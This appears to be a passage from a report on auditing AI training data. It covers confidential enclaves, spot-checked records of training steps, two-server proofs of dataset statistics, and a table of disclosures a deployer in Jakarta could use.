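*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that researchers have used enclaves to evaluate a small language model while keeping both sides' material confidential, but that the method must become much more efficient before it can be used on the most advanced models. Counting the regions in a sample of documents takes far less computing than running such a model, so enclaves may be practical for that task sooner.

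The auditor also has to know that the sample comes from the data the developer used. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of the data and the model's weights at every training step, in a chain that nobody can alter unnoticed. The system then repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they give the recorded results. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, a developer who falsifies 300 steps has about a 5 per cent chance that none of them is checked. This lengthened training by at most 19 per cent for a model with 2 billion weights. Liu and Sharma have not tested the system on anything larger, and it relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording program.

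Their method can confirm whether particular text was in the training data, but proving what share of the data came from each region requires a different one. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a way to prove a statistical property of a dataset without revealing the data. The developer splits the data into coded pieces and sends them to two servers, which different companies could run. Neither server can read the data alone, but together they can calculate the result. The result would still depend on accurate region labels.

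| Disclosure | What a deployer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Regional and language shares by stage | Choose a model with more local text, or add local data if every model has little |
| Raters' locations and instructions | Repeat the ratings with local people, and test the subjects the instructions cover |
| Base and teacher models | Check for known faults, and choose a model with a different origin |
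| A confidential audit | Rely on the findings in choosing a model, or decline to deploy if the developer refuses an audit |

If the Jakarta company can neither learn enough about the training data nor test the advice well enough, it could still use the model to book appointments and leave family conflicts to human counsellors.
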